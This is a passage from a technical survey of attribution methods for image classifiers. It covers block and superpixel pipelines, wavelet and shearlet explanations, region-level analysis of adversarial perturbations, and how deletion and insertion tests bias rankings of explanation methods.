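Pihlgren and Främling tested how much such choices matter in a comparison first posted in 2024 and since revised. They split several block methods into steps and recombined the steps into more than 300 pipelines. They used each pipeline to explain the top predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. This took nearly a billion forward passes.

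The blocks were either cells of a 7 by 7 grid or superpixels from SLIC, which started from 49 centres. The baseline was the average colour of ImageNet. Every sampling design was used with four scoring rules: RISE, LIME (here with equal weights), KernelSHAP ("SHAP" in the tables) and PDA, which scores a block as the original output minus the average output with that block hidden.

(A fifth rule, CIU, ran only with the designs that hide or keep a single block, so its averages are not comparable.)

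The next table gives the Symmetric Relevance Gain in per cent, averaged over all pipelines with the settings shown. Higher is better. "Per block" means each block's score is copied to its pixels, and "per pixel" means the mask-weighted average above. All four rows use masks smoothed with a Gaussian filter. RISE's original bilinear masks work only on a grid, where they gave nearly the same results.

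| Blocks | Scores drawn | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Per block | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels | Per block | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels | Per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Drawing the scores per pixel helped in every case, by 1.6 to 2.1 points on the grid and 0.5 to 0.8 on superpixels. Switching from the grid to superpixels helped more, since superpixels with copied scores beat the smoothly drawn grid under all four rules. This is plausible because a superpixel's border already follows an edge in the picture, so there is less error for blending to correct.

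The sampling design, meaning which blocks each altered copy hides, made a much larger difference:

| Blocks hidden in each copy | Number of copies | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one | Up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| A random half | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| A random half | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
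| A random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| As few or as many as possible | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| As few or as many as possible | 400 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| As few or as many as possible | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

With at least 400 random copies, the four scoring rules differ by less than two points, which supports Pihlgren and Främling's conclusion that the rule matters little. With 50 random copies, LIME and SHAP perform far worse. Their linear model has 50 unknowns (49 block effects and a constant), so 50 outputs leave no extra data to average out the noise.

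The last design imitates KernelSHAP's default. It starts with copies that hide almost none or almost all of the blocks, then works towards copies that hide about half. Surprisingly, it did worse than random sampling even for SHAP. This is probably because the classifier gives very different outputs for nearly intact and nearly hidden copies, so a block's average depends on how many of each kind it happens to appear in.

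The same design explains RISE's lead of about one point over PDA in the first table. Pihlgren and Främling attribute the lead to limited sample sizes, but the two rules score the same in all but the last two rows of the second table, even in the row with only 50 random copies.

The measure hides the picture in ten stages, from nothing to everything, so each stage after the first hides another ninth of the pixels, or about five and a half blocks. Steps this coarse are a weak test of whether a map is right about detail inside a block. When pixels have equal scores, as they do throughout a copied block, the test removes them in an arbitrary fixed order, which may put copied maps at a disadvantage. Pihlgren and Främling left out RISE's random shifts of the grid because the other rules cannot use them. They add that nobody knows whether a higher score makes a map more useful to people.

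### Changing a block's brightness

Rebuilding the input starts from a coarse version of the image. Each block has n pixels with brightnesses x_1 to x_n and is represented by one number z, either the sum of the brightnesses or their mean. When z changes by a small amount δ, the change is spread evenly over the block.

- If z is the sum, each pixel changes by δ/n, because n changes of that size add up to δ.
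- If z is the mean, each pixel changes by δ, because the mean moves exactly as far as the pixels do.

By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the target score to z is each pixel's slope times that pixel's share of the change, added up over the block:

sensitivity to the sum = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i, the mean of the pixel gradients;

sensitivity to the mean = Σ ∂f/∂x_i, the total of the pixel gradients.

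Averaging a gradient map over a block and summing it therefore describe the same experiment in different units. For a 16-by-16-pixel block, the sum is 256 times the mean. The choice of unit can change how blocks of different sizes rank, because the mean measures the effect of adding one unit to the block's total pixel value, which changes each pixel less in a large block than in a small one. Readers need to know which unit a "sensitivity per block" figure uses.

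The formulas hold for very small changes. For a larger change, such as brightening a block by a tenth of the range, running the classifier on the altered picture is enough. This takes one forward pass per block and no gradients.

There are two ways to make the altered picture, and they are easy to confuse:

picture with its detail kept = x + (the change in z, spread over the block);

picture from blocks alone = (the new z, spread over the block).

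If z does not change, the first formula returns the original picture. The second returns a mosaic of flat squares, because one number per block cannot store the detail inside it. The score of a changed mosaic should therefore be compared with that of the unchanged mosaic. Suppose the target score is 10 for the original picture and 4 for the mosaic, and brightening one block of the mosaic gives 4.5. Comparing this with 10 suggests a fall of 5.5, although the brightening raised the score by 0.5. Even with the right comparison, the result describes how the classifier treats mosaics, and its slopes there may be quite different from those at the original picture.

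### A block with stripes

Brightening a block and removing its detail can give opposite impressions of its importance. Take a block of four pixels in a row with brightnesses (1, 0, 1, 0), and a classifier that looks for stripes:

f = 3(x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4) = 3(1 − 0 + 1 − 0) = 6.

The slopes are 3, −3, 3 and −3, so their total and their mean are both zero. Raising every pixel by the same amount leaves f at 6, whatever the amount. Filling the block with its mean, 0.5, makes all four pixels equal and lowers f to 0. A classifier that only adds up brightness behaves the other way round:

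| Classifier | Original | Every pixel raised by 0.1 | Filled with its mean | Filled with black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3(x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0 |

Changing every pixel in a block by the same amount tests whether the classifier relies on the block's brightness, while filling the block with its own mean tests whether it relies on the detail inside. HiPe uses the mean fill, so it can give a score of zero to a patch of evenly blue sky even if the classifier uses the blue, because the fill leaves the patch unchanged.

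Black removes both, and the fall in the score splits into two parts:

f(original) − f(black) = [f(original) − f(filled with mean)] + [f(filled with mean) − f(black)].

The first bracket is the effect of the detail, and the second is the effect of the brightness. They are 6 and 0 for the stripe classifier, and 0 and 2 for the other. Measuring both takes two forward passes per block instead of one. In a real network, the split also depends on which is removed first, because brightness may matter more while the detail is still there.

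### From blocks to Haar wavelets

The mean fill treats all the detail in a block as one thing. The Haar wavelet transform separates it by size. It replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels by their mean and half their difference, then does the same to the means, and so on. For four pixels in a row this gives one overall mean M, one coarse difference D between the left and right halves, and two fine differences d_1 and d_2. The pixels follow from them exactly:

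x_1 = M + D + d_1, x_2 = M + D − d_1,

x_3 = M − D + d_2, x_4 = M − D − d_2.

In the striped block M is 0.5, D is 0, and d_1 and d_2 are both 0.5. Substituting the four equations into the stripe classifier gives

f = 6d_1 + 6d_2 = 3 + 3 = 6.

The wavelet coefficients M and D have dropped out, leaving only d_1 and d_2, so the classifier relies only on the finest detail, equally on the left and right. The coefficients show directly what kind of feature matters, whereas a pixel gradient map shows four slopes of alternating sign and a pooled map shows zero.

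In a two-dimensional image, the Haar transform works on squares of two by two pixels and gives separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Danese and colleagues point out that WaFR's baseline, which fills a suitably aligned square block with its mean, is the same as setting all the Haar detail inside the block to zero. When they used this baseline instead of a constant grey, the share of the map's positive score inside the defect boxes of the VisA photographs rose by 0.093, and the average number of passes the search needed fell from 143 to 98.

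The standard transform scales its coefficients so that a coarse coefficient equals the sum of the block's pixel values divided by √n, where n is the number of pixels in the block. The sensitivity to that coefficient is then the sum of the pixel gradients divided by √n. For a block 16 pixels on a side, this is 1/16 of the sum, whereas the mean gradient is 1/256 of it. Plain gradients of coarse and fine coefficients are therefore comparable only under a stated scaling. Multiplying each gradient by its coefficient removes this dependence, because rescaling a coefficient changes its gradient by the inverse factor.

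### Hiding coefficients instead of pixels

Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, apply random masks to an image's wavelet coefficients instead of to the image itself. Their method, WCAM, computes the wavelet transform, divides the array of coefficients into 784 groups with a 28 by 28 grid, weakens random groups, and inverts the transform to get an altered picture. Each group's score is its total Sobol index. With the recommended eight designs, one explanation takes 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 forward passes.

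In return, the map shows the size of the details the classifier relies on, as well as their location. For a photograph of a fox, it marked the ear at several scales, from details of one to two pixels, such as fur, to the larger ones that form its outline. It marked only the overall shape of the hind leg, at four to eight pixels. An ordinary heat map would have marked both the ear and the leg without showing this difference in scale.

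Much of this is lost when the result goes back to an ordinary heat map. Kasmi and colleagues added up the scores of all scales at each place and measured the correlation between the scores of sets of features and the effect of removing them, on 100 ImageNet pictures:

| Network | WCAM | WCAM, summed over scales | Sobol indices on image blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.197 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| ResNet50 | 0.191 | −0.037 | 0.108 |
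| MobileNet | 0.105 | 0.020 | −0.036 |
| EfficientNet | 0.187 | −0.016 | 0.013 |

They describe the summed version as similar to other methods, but on three of the four networks it scored lowest of all the methods they tested. One reason may be that coarse coefficients matter most to the prediction, and a grid of only 7 by 7 groups covers the coarsest level. WCAM also did worse than Sobol indices on image blocks in Danese and colleagues' test on composites of four photographs, where it put 57% of its positive score in the right quarter, compared with 69% for the Sobol indices. Wavelets aren't worth the extra computation if the goal is only to find where the evidence lies.

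### Explanations that are pictures

CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, searches for one good mask instead of averaging over many random ones. With coefficients h, a mask s between 0 and 1 and random noise v, it minimises

average distance between f(x) and f(rebuild(s ⊙ h + (1 − s) ⊙ v)) + λ × Σ s_i.

The first term keeps the classifier's output close to the original. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes every coefficient that stays in the picture. Finally, the method rebuilds a greyscale picture from the coefficients it kept.

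This picture is an image that is enough for the classifier to keep its decision. Kolek and colleagues stress that it is not a heat map, and that a bright area is not necessarily important. A few coarse coefficients can cover a large area with a smooth tone, while sharp detail takes many fine ones. Detail that survives is therefore likely to matter, and the classifier can do without detail that has been blurred. A network labelled one photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The CartoonX picture looks like a man holding a baby, which may explain the mistake, but this evidence is only suggestive because it depends on the viewer interpreting the shape as a baby.

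Some CartoonX pictures made no sense. Most wavelets gave consistent pictures, but Haar wavelets gave images built of large squares, because removing the fine differences replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. For example, four pixels with brightnesses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, which turns an even slope into a step twice as high as any in the original. CartoonX also needs the network's gradients, and it took 45 seconds for one picture, compared with half a second for Integrated Gradients.

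*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX to address the blurry, hard-to-interpret areas that CartoonX often leaves. ShearletX adds a penalty on the total brightness left in the picture, which removes these areas unless the classification depends on them. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and come in many orientations, so a few of them can trace an edge. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child. A smooth pixel mask cannot do this where the strings cross the child, because it keeps or removes everything in a small area together.

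Optimising a mask can also add shapes that are not in the image. When Kolek and colleagues optimised a separate mask value for every pixel, with no smoothness requirement, the result for a photograph of a barn included a new barn shape created by the mask. They measure such artefacts by counting the edge pixels in the explanation that are not edges in the photograph, then dividing by the number of edge pixels in the photograph. On 500 ImageNet pictures, pixel masks with no smoothness requirement scored extremely high and smooth pixel masks scored close to zero. ShearletX and a wavelet version with the same penalty scored a little above the smooth masks.

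They also prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges, and that masking wavelet coefficients cannot create new points of abrupt change. The proofs treat an image as a continuous function with infinitely fine detail. In a digital picture the guarantee is only approximate, which is why the measurements matter. (ShearletX is about five times slower than smooth pixel masks.)

### Gradients of wavelet coefficients

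One can also skip the masks and differentiate. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute the slope of the target score for each coefficient with a method called WAM. Their formula is the chain rule used above for blocks, with the inverse wavelet transform in place of the even spread:

slope for coefficient j = Σ_i (slope for pixel i) × (change in pixel i per unit of coefficient j).

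The coefficients rebuild the picture exactly, so the slopes are measured on the real photograph, not a mosaic. One version of WAM averages these slopes over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. Another applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients and keeps that method's completeness. Completeness does not require a smooth wavelet, although Kasmi and colleagues say it does and exclude Haar. With any wavelet, the rebuilt pixels are weighted sums of the coefficients, as in the four equations for the striped block, and a weighted sum always has a derivative.

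On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an EfficientNet, the integrated version had an insertion score of 0.447 and a deletion score of 0.049, compared with 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM and 0.129 and 0.119 for ordinary SmoothGrad. The scores differ widely between these methods, but in a separate check on images they agreed to eight decimal places for three different wavelets, even though the maps visibly emphasise different features, such as sharp transitions with Haar and textures with Daubechies wavelets. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which wavelet to use.

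Adding up the scores at each scale gives a profile of how much a network relies on fine and coarse detail. On average over 1,000 pictures, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine detail than three adversarially trained ones, which agrees with earlier work that filtered the images. These profiles are safer for comparing networks than for describing a single network. When Kasmi and colleagues reset a ResNet-18's layers one after another, the integrated maps changed less than the smoothed ones. They attribute this to even random networks favouring coarse scales.

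## Removing an adversarial perturbation block by block

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "computer" for a photograph of a badger. The difference between the altered picture and the original is the perturbation, and it often covers the whole image. Removing it block by block can help show which parts of it make the network err.

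A block probe is well suited to studying an adversarial perturbation because removing part of the perturbation restores the original pixels, whereas removing part of a photograph requires a guess about what to put in its place. The result still looks like an ordinary photograph, without the artefacts caused by covering blocks with grey squares.

### One score per pixel

The pixel-level answer is the adversarial saliency map, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016. It combines the slopes of the logits for different classes at the original picture. The full formula uses every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 of them, so Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, kept only two. With Z_t for the logit of the target class and Z_0 for that of the true class, the score of input number i is

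(∂Z_t/∂x_i) × |∂Z_0/∂x_i|,

unless the first slope is negative or the second is positive, in which case the score is 0. An input with slopes of 2 and −3 scores 6, because raising it helps the target class and hurts the true one. The rule is strict: an input with slopes of 8 and 0.1 scores 0, although raising it would close the gap between the two classes faster.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) object that a pixel-level saliency map scores each pixel, and even each colour channel, separately, ignoring their joint effect. Suppose the target logit contains the term 10ab, where a and b are the changes to two pixels. In the original image, a and b are both 0, so the term's slope with respect to each is also 0, yet changing both pixels by 1 raises the logit by 10.

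The map also depends only on the picture and the two classes, so it is the same for every perturbation aimed at that target. It shows where the picture is vulnerable to a tiny change, but not what a particular perturbation did.

### One region at a time

In the 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues start from a finished adversarial example x′ and divide its perturbation into square regions, which measure 13 by 13 pixels for ImageNet. A 299 by 299 pixel image therefore has a 23 by 23 grid of 529 regions, and scoring them takes 530 forward passes.

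For each region i, they subtract that region's part of the perturbation, δ_i, and record two changes:

d_0 = max(Z_0(x′ − δ_i) − Z_0(x′), ξ), the recovery of the true class;

d_t = max(Z_t(x′) − Z_t(x′ − δ_i), ξ), the fall of the target class.

The small positive number ξ replaces any change that is negative or smaller than ξ. The region's score is the sum of the two changes, and the promotion-suppression ratio compares them:

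s = d_0 + d_t,

r = log₂(d_t / d_0).

If r is above 1, the target class changed more than twice as much as the true class, and the region is "promotion-dominated". If r is below −1, the true class changed more than twice as much as the target class, and the region is "suppression-dominated". Regions with r between these values are balanced.

Suppose the altered badger image has a logit of 9 for "computer" and 6 for "badger", and restoring one region changes these to 7 and 6.5. Then d_t = 2 and d_0 = 0.5, so s = 2.5 and r = log₂(4) = 2. This part of the perturbation worked mainly by raising the "computer" logit. The network still classifies the image as "computer" after the region is restored, because 7 is greater than 6.5.

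### Strong regions and important regions

Xu and colleagues examined 5,000 adversarial examples from ImageNet, using four attacks and two networks, a 101-layer ResNet and Inception v3. They measured the correlation between a region's score and the strength of its perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared changes). The correlation was highest for Str, the attack from the 2018 paper, which confines its changes to a few regions. It was lower for C&W and EAD, and lowest for IFGSM.

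The paper's explanation is that IFGSM changes every pixel. That can't be the full explanation, because C&W changed slightly more of the image's 268,203 pixel values than IFGSM did (268,117 against 266,031 on the ResNet). IFGSM also spreads its changes more evenly. On average, its largest single change was about four times its mean change, compared with about forty times for C&W.

When a perturbation is equally strong everywhere, its strength doesn't show which regions matter most. Suppose the gap between the two classes has a slope of 3 in one region and 1 in another. A perturbation that changes the first region by 3 and the second by 1 has effects of 9 and 1, so the region it changes more is also the more important one. A perturbation that changes both regions by 2 has effects of 6 and 2, so the first region still matters more even though the strength is the same in both.

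The high correlations are partly a product of the attacks. C&W, EAD and Str all penalise the size of the perturbation, which favours large changes only where the network is sensitive to them. Str also groups pixels by the same 13-pixel grid that Xu and colleagues used for scoring, and it leaves many regions untouched. By definition, an untouched region has no perturbation strength and removing its perturbation has no effect, so these regions raise Str's correlation whatever the network does.

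### Overlap with class activation maps

Xu and colleagues then asked whether perturbations fall on the parts of the picture that the network uses. For this they turned to class activation maps, which are coarse maps of the same kind as Grad-CAM's. They marked the highest 30% of each map and computed the interpretability score from the 2018 paper:

size of the perturbation inside the marked area / size of the whole perturbation,

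where size again means the square root of the sum of squares. A score of 1 means that the whole perturbation lies inside the marked area. Because of the square root, a perturbation spread evenly over the picture scores √0.3, or about 0.55, and not 0.3.

Str had the highest scores and IFGSM the lowest. Results were similar whether the map came from Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) or RISE. In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues report average scores over 500 examples of 0.65 for C&W and 0.77 for Str. Squaring these gives the share of the squared change that falls inside the marked area, 42% for C&W and 59% for Str. The overlap is only partial, and the score's name is misleading because a perturbation outside the marked area may still have a good explanation.

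The promotion-suppression ratio separates regions where the perturbation mainly suppresses the original label from regions where it mainly promotes the target label, which overlap alone can't show. In a photograph of a Japanese spaniel perturbed to be classified as "bullfrog", the suppressing regions lay on the dog's face, where the map for "Japanese spaniel" was strongest. The promoting regions lay where the perturbed image's map for "bullfrog" was strongest. The promoting regions moved when the target for the same photograph was "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer".

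This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A class activation map is also an attribution map and has its own errors, so agreement between the two maps doesn't prove that either is correct. The target-class map also comes from the altered picture, so the perturbation helped create the pattern that is supposed to explain it.

A more direct test allowed changes only where the map for the true class was high. For a flatworm image perturbed to be classified as "knot", the strongest region then needed a strength of 1.2, compared with 0.25 without the restriction. This fits the idea that the perturbation also has to promote the target class elsewhere, though it is only one example.

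### What a low score means

Removing a whole region captures joint effects among its pixels that the adversarial saliency map misses. But removing one region at a time can still miss redundant regions, as happened with the two goldfish.

Xu and colleagues tested the low-scoring regions as a group by dropping those that made up the lowest 30% of the total score and computing a new perturbation confined to the rest. The table gives the averages for the ResNet.

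| Attack | Numbers changed, whole picture | Numbers changed, high-scoring regions only | Size, whole picture | Size, high-scoring regions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.625 | 1.87 |
| C&W | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.697 | 0.727 |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.520 | 1.233 |
| Str | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.250 | 1.132 |

The confined perturbations still fooled the network every time, except those made with IFGSM, which succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that many of the original changes were redundant. The scores do identify regions sufficient for an attack, but each confined perturbation is a new one, so the changes still allowed could have grown or shifted to make up for the missing ones.

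In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues ran a test without that compensation. They deleted the smallest changes from finished C&W perturbations until the perturbations altered no more of the picture than Str does. Only 6.7% still fooled the network. C&W keeps its perturbations barely large enough to succeed, so even a modest loss can make them fail. The changes in a low-scoring region may therefore be necessary to a particular perturbation even if changes elsewhere could replace them.

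### The effect of clipping

Without the ξ, the two changes would add up to the region's removal score for the gap between the target and true logits. In the badger example, removing the region's perturbation reduces the gap by 2.5, from 9 − 6 = 3 to 7 − 6.5 = 0.5.

Clipping breaks this link. Suppose restoring another region lowers "computer" from 9 to 7 but also lowers "badger" from 6 to 4.5. The gap falls only from 3 to 2.5, so the region contributed 0.5. Since the change for "badger" is negative, ξ replaces it, and the region scores about 2. It also gets a very high ratio, as if its only effect were to promote "computer". A region that hinders the attack on both counts gets ξ twice, so its ratio is log₂(1) = 0 and it counts as balanced. (Xu and colleagues' pictures avoid most such cases by showing only the top 70% of regions.)

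Clipping can even create a correlation where there was none. For example, if four regions have strengths of 4, 4, 1 and 1 and effects on the target logit of 4, −4, 1 and −1, the correlation between strength and effect is zero. Replacing the negative effects with zeros raises it to 0.46. The distortion may be small in practice, because most parts of an efficient perturbation probably help the attack, but the paper gives no unclipped results to compare.

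### Other ways to divide the perturbation

Xu and colleagues chose 13 pixels empirically and used no other size for ImageNet, so their results don't show how much the scores and ratios depend on the grid. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) addressed two of the weaknesses, one-at-a-time removal and fixed squares, in separate experiments.

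In the first, they computed Shapley values for the regions of an 8 by 8 grid. Their scores instead measure how much smaller the perturbation can be if the attack may use a given region. They compared perturbations that minimise the total squared change with ones that limit the largest single change. Across three networks and four datasets, the two sets of region scores overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The two sets of perturbation strengths overlapped by only 0.47 to 0.67. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would overlap by about 0.5.

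In one portrait, the second kind of perturbation covered the picture evenly, but the important regions were mostly on the face. This supports the view that when a perturbation is spread evenly, its strength in a region is a poor guide to that region's importance. But each comparison used only ten samples.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues based the blocks on interactions between regions. They started with squares of 4 by 4 pixels and repeatedly merged neighbours whose joint Shapley value differed most from the sum of their separate values. The resulting components did not match visible objects or parts. One covered a girl's neck, some of her hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. Square grids and superpixels that follow visible edges will both cut through such components.

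They also sorted the components much as Xu and colleagues sorted regions, by removing each one and checking which class changed more. For a ResNet-50 trained on Pascal VOC photographs, 31.6% of the components acted mainly on the true class. After adversarial training, that share rose to 48.2%, and the share of components lying mostly on the object rose from 60.8% to 89.2%. The balance between promotion and suppression therefore depends on the network as well as the attack.

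### Perturbations that use only a few regions

Later work has focused on group-sparse perturbations, which, like those of Str, leave most regions of the picture unchanged. In *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) changed on average fewer than 9 of 423 regions in ImageNet pictures. In their examples, these regions generally covered the areas that class activation maps highlight, whereas perturbations restricted to a few individual pixels sometimes missed the object. They suggest that an isolated background pixel can be unusually effective, but that the regions with the largest total effect tend to lie on the object. For one photograph of a killer whale, both the perturbation and the map highlighted the trainer, which may mean that the network had learned to associate trainers with killer whales.

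In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023) note that the number of changed regions depends heavily on how the pixels are partitioned, which is the border problem again. They instead count every overlapping square patch that contains a change. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, a solid square of 64 changed pixels touches 225 patches, while 64 changed pixels scattered far apart touch 4,096. The count is therefore lower for compact changes, and it doesn't depend on where a grid is placed. They report that their perturbations match salient regions better than those of earlier methods.

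Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, computed the interpretability score using the adversarial saliency map instead of a class activation map. Their perturbations overlapped with the saliency map more than Str's did, and about as much as Zhu and colleagues' did. Some overlap is to be expected, because both the attacks and the map use the network's gradients.

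The perturbation images are less clear-cut than the scores. On ordinary networks, Heshmati and colleagues found that the perturbations lay only partly on the object. On a vision transformer, even perturbations that did not group pixels into regions followed the network's patches. On two networks built to resist attacks, the perturbations became visible and began to look like the target class, but the target "snail" produced different shapes in each network.

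## Do the tests of explanations favour blocks or pixels?

Whether a perturbation overlaps with a saliency map depends on the map, so it matters which maps are reliable. Researchers usually judge this with automatic tests, but most of these tests also perturb the image. A deletion test, like a block method, has to fix how many pixels to remove at a time and what to replace them with, which favours maps made with similar choices. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that a brute-force search for the most damaging removals, which is closely related to occlusion, gives the best possible result in such a test.

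### From a map to a number

The deletion and insertion tests remove or restore pixels in a map's order of importance and measure the area under the resulting curve. Both tests require one score per pixel and a filler for missing pixels. In *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of Integrated Gradients, each pixel's score is the largest of its three colour values, ignoring sign. The filler is a copy of the picture blurred by averaging over a square window about a tenth of the picture's width, or 23 pixels for a standard picture.

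Both choices affect the result. When the ranking ignores signs, strong evidence against the class ranks near the top, and removing it raises the class's probability. Blurring, like a mean fill, barely changes a patch of even blue sky, so correctly marking the sky adds little to a map's score.

### Two correct maps, two different winners

The number of pixels removed at a time can decide which map scores better. For example, a picture might have two blocks of two pixels each, with a1 and a2 in one block and b1 and b2 in the other. The target score gets 8 points if a1 or a2 is visible, and 6 points if b1 is visible. Pixel b2 has no effect.

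The pixel map contains Shapley values of 4 for a1, 4 for a2, 6 for b1 and 0 for b2. The block map contains removal scores of 8 for the block with a1 and a2, and 6 for the other block. Each map is correct by its own definition. In the table, a lower average is better, and block removal starts with the block that contains the highest-scoring pixel.

| Removal | Map | Order | Target score at each stage | Average |
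|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | Pixel map | b1, a1, a2, b2 | 14, 8, 8, 0, 0 | 6.0 |
| One pixel at a time | Block map | a1, a2, b1, b2 | 14, 14, 6, 0, 0 | 6.8 |
| One block at a time | Pixel map | b block, a block | 14, 8, 0 | 7.3 |
| One block at a time | Block map | a block, b block | 14, 6, 0 | 6.7 |

The pixel map wins when the test removes single pixels, because b1 costs the classifier 6 points in one step while the 8 points take two. When the test removes blocks, each takes one step, so it is better to start with the 8 points. (The block map gives b1 and b2 the same score. Removing b2 first would make its average in the second row even worse, at 8.0.)

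A third version of the test averages the pixel scores in each block before sorting. The averages are 4 and 3, so the test now removes the blocks in the same order for both maps, and the maps tie.

### Coarse maps do well on insertion, sparse maps on deletion

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight methods on ImageNet photographs. The table shows six of them on a ResNet-50, and two whose maps they blurred afterwards. Higher scores are better for insertion and the pointing game, and lower scores are better for deletion and ROAD. ROAD is a version of the deletion test that fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours instead of a constant colour.

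| Map | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 91.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 86.3% |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 | 80.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 83.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 81.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 89.5% |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 | 82.1% |
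| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 | 89.0% |

RISE and Grad-CAM, which give smooth, coarse maps, have the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score and one of the worst insertion scores. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (*MorphoSHAP*, 2026) found the same pattern on ImageNet, averaging over three networks that included a vision transformer. Integrated Gradients did better than KernelSHAP with superpixels on deletion, where lower is better (0.144 against 0.223), and worse on insertion, where higher is better (0.435 against 0.736).

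The tests separate methods by how scattered the high scores in their maps are, which doesn't always match whether a method works on blocks or single pixels. Occlusion alters blocks, but its results resemble those of the gradient methods. LRP scores single pixels and does well on both tests.

Removing scattered pixels harms a classifier both by taking away information and by leaving isolated pixels that make the picture unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates these two effects. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the score fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. It treats this pattern as an adversarial effect. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

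The ROAD column supports this explanation. Integrated Gradients ranks first among the six unblurred maps on the ordinary deletion test but falls to fifth when the filler blends in, while RISE rises from fifth to first.

Blurring a saliency map adds no information about the classifier, but it raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.387 to 0.565. The blur may have removed speckle that was just noise. Insertion may also give higher scores to any map that restores pixels in connected patches, because a convolutional network can't recognise much in scattered dots. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

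Vandersmissen and Oramas also found that, for each method, insertion and deletion scores were negatively correlated (about −0.64 to −0.72) when both were oriented so that higher meant better. They conclude that the two tests define a good explanation in opposing ways. The photographs may account for part of the negative correlation. When a classifier is very confident about the intact picture, the curves for both tests tend to be high, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score regardless of the map.

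### Forty ways to remove the same evidence

Blücher and colleagues measured how much the ranking of explanation methods depends on how parts of the image are removed. They combined four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), five fillers and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, then used each to rank the same methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important superpixels first and 23 when they removed the least important first.

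Integrated Gradients ranked either first or last against LRP and the plain gradient, depending on the order in which the test removed regions and how it filled the gaps. When the test removed the most important regions first, Integrated Gradients ranked first if content from other training images filled the gaps and last if a diffusion model filled them. When the test removed the least important regions first, it ranked last with content from training images and first with the diffusion model.

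The number of superpixels was the best single predictor of which ranking a set-up would give, closely followed by the filler. The filler's effect also depended on superpixel size. With the same share of the picture hidden, simple fillers such as the mean colour disturbed the classifier less when the superpixels were large, while inpainting disturbed it less when they were small. Training mattered too. One of the two ResNet-50s was trained on heavily altered pictures, and it still identified the right class with high confidence when flat patches covered much of the photograph.

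Blücher and colleagues explain the disagreement by how far each test lets a map improve on random order. Let R be the average class probability when superpixels are removed in random order. Removing the most important superpixels first could at best lower this average to 0, a gain of R. Removing the least important first could at best raise it to 1, a gain of 1 − R. If the filler ruins the prediction almost at once and R is 0.1, the first test has very little room to separate good maps from bad ones. The second test has equally little room when R is 0.9.

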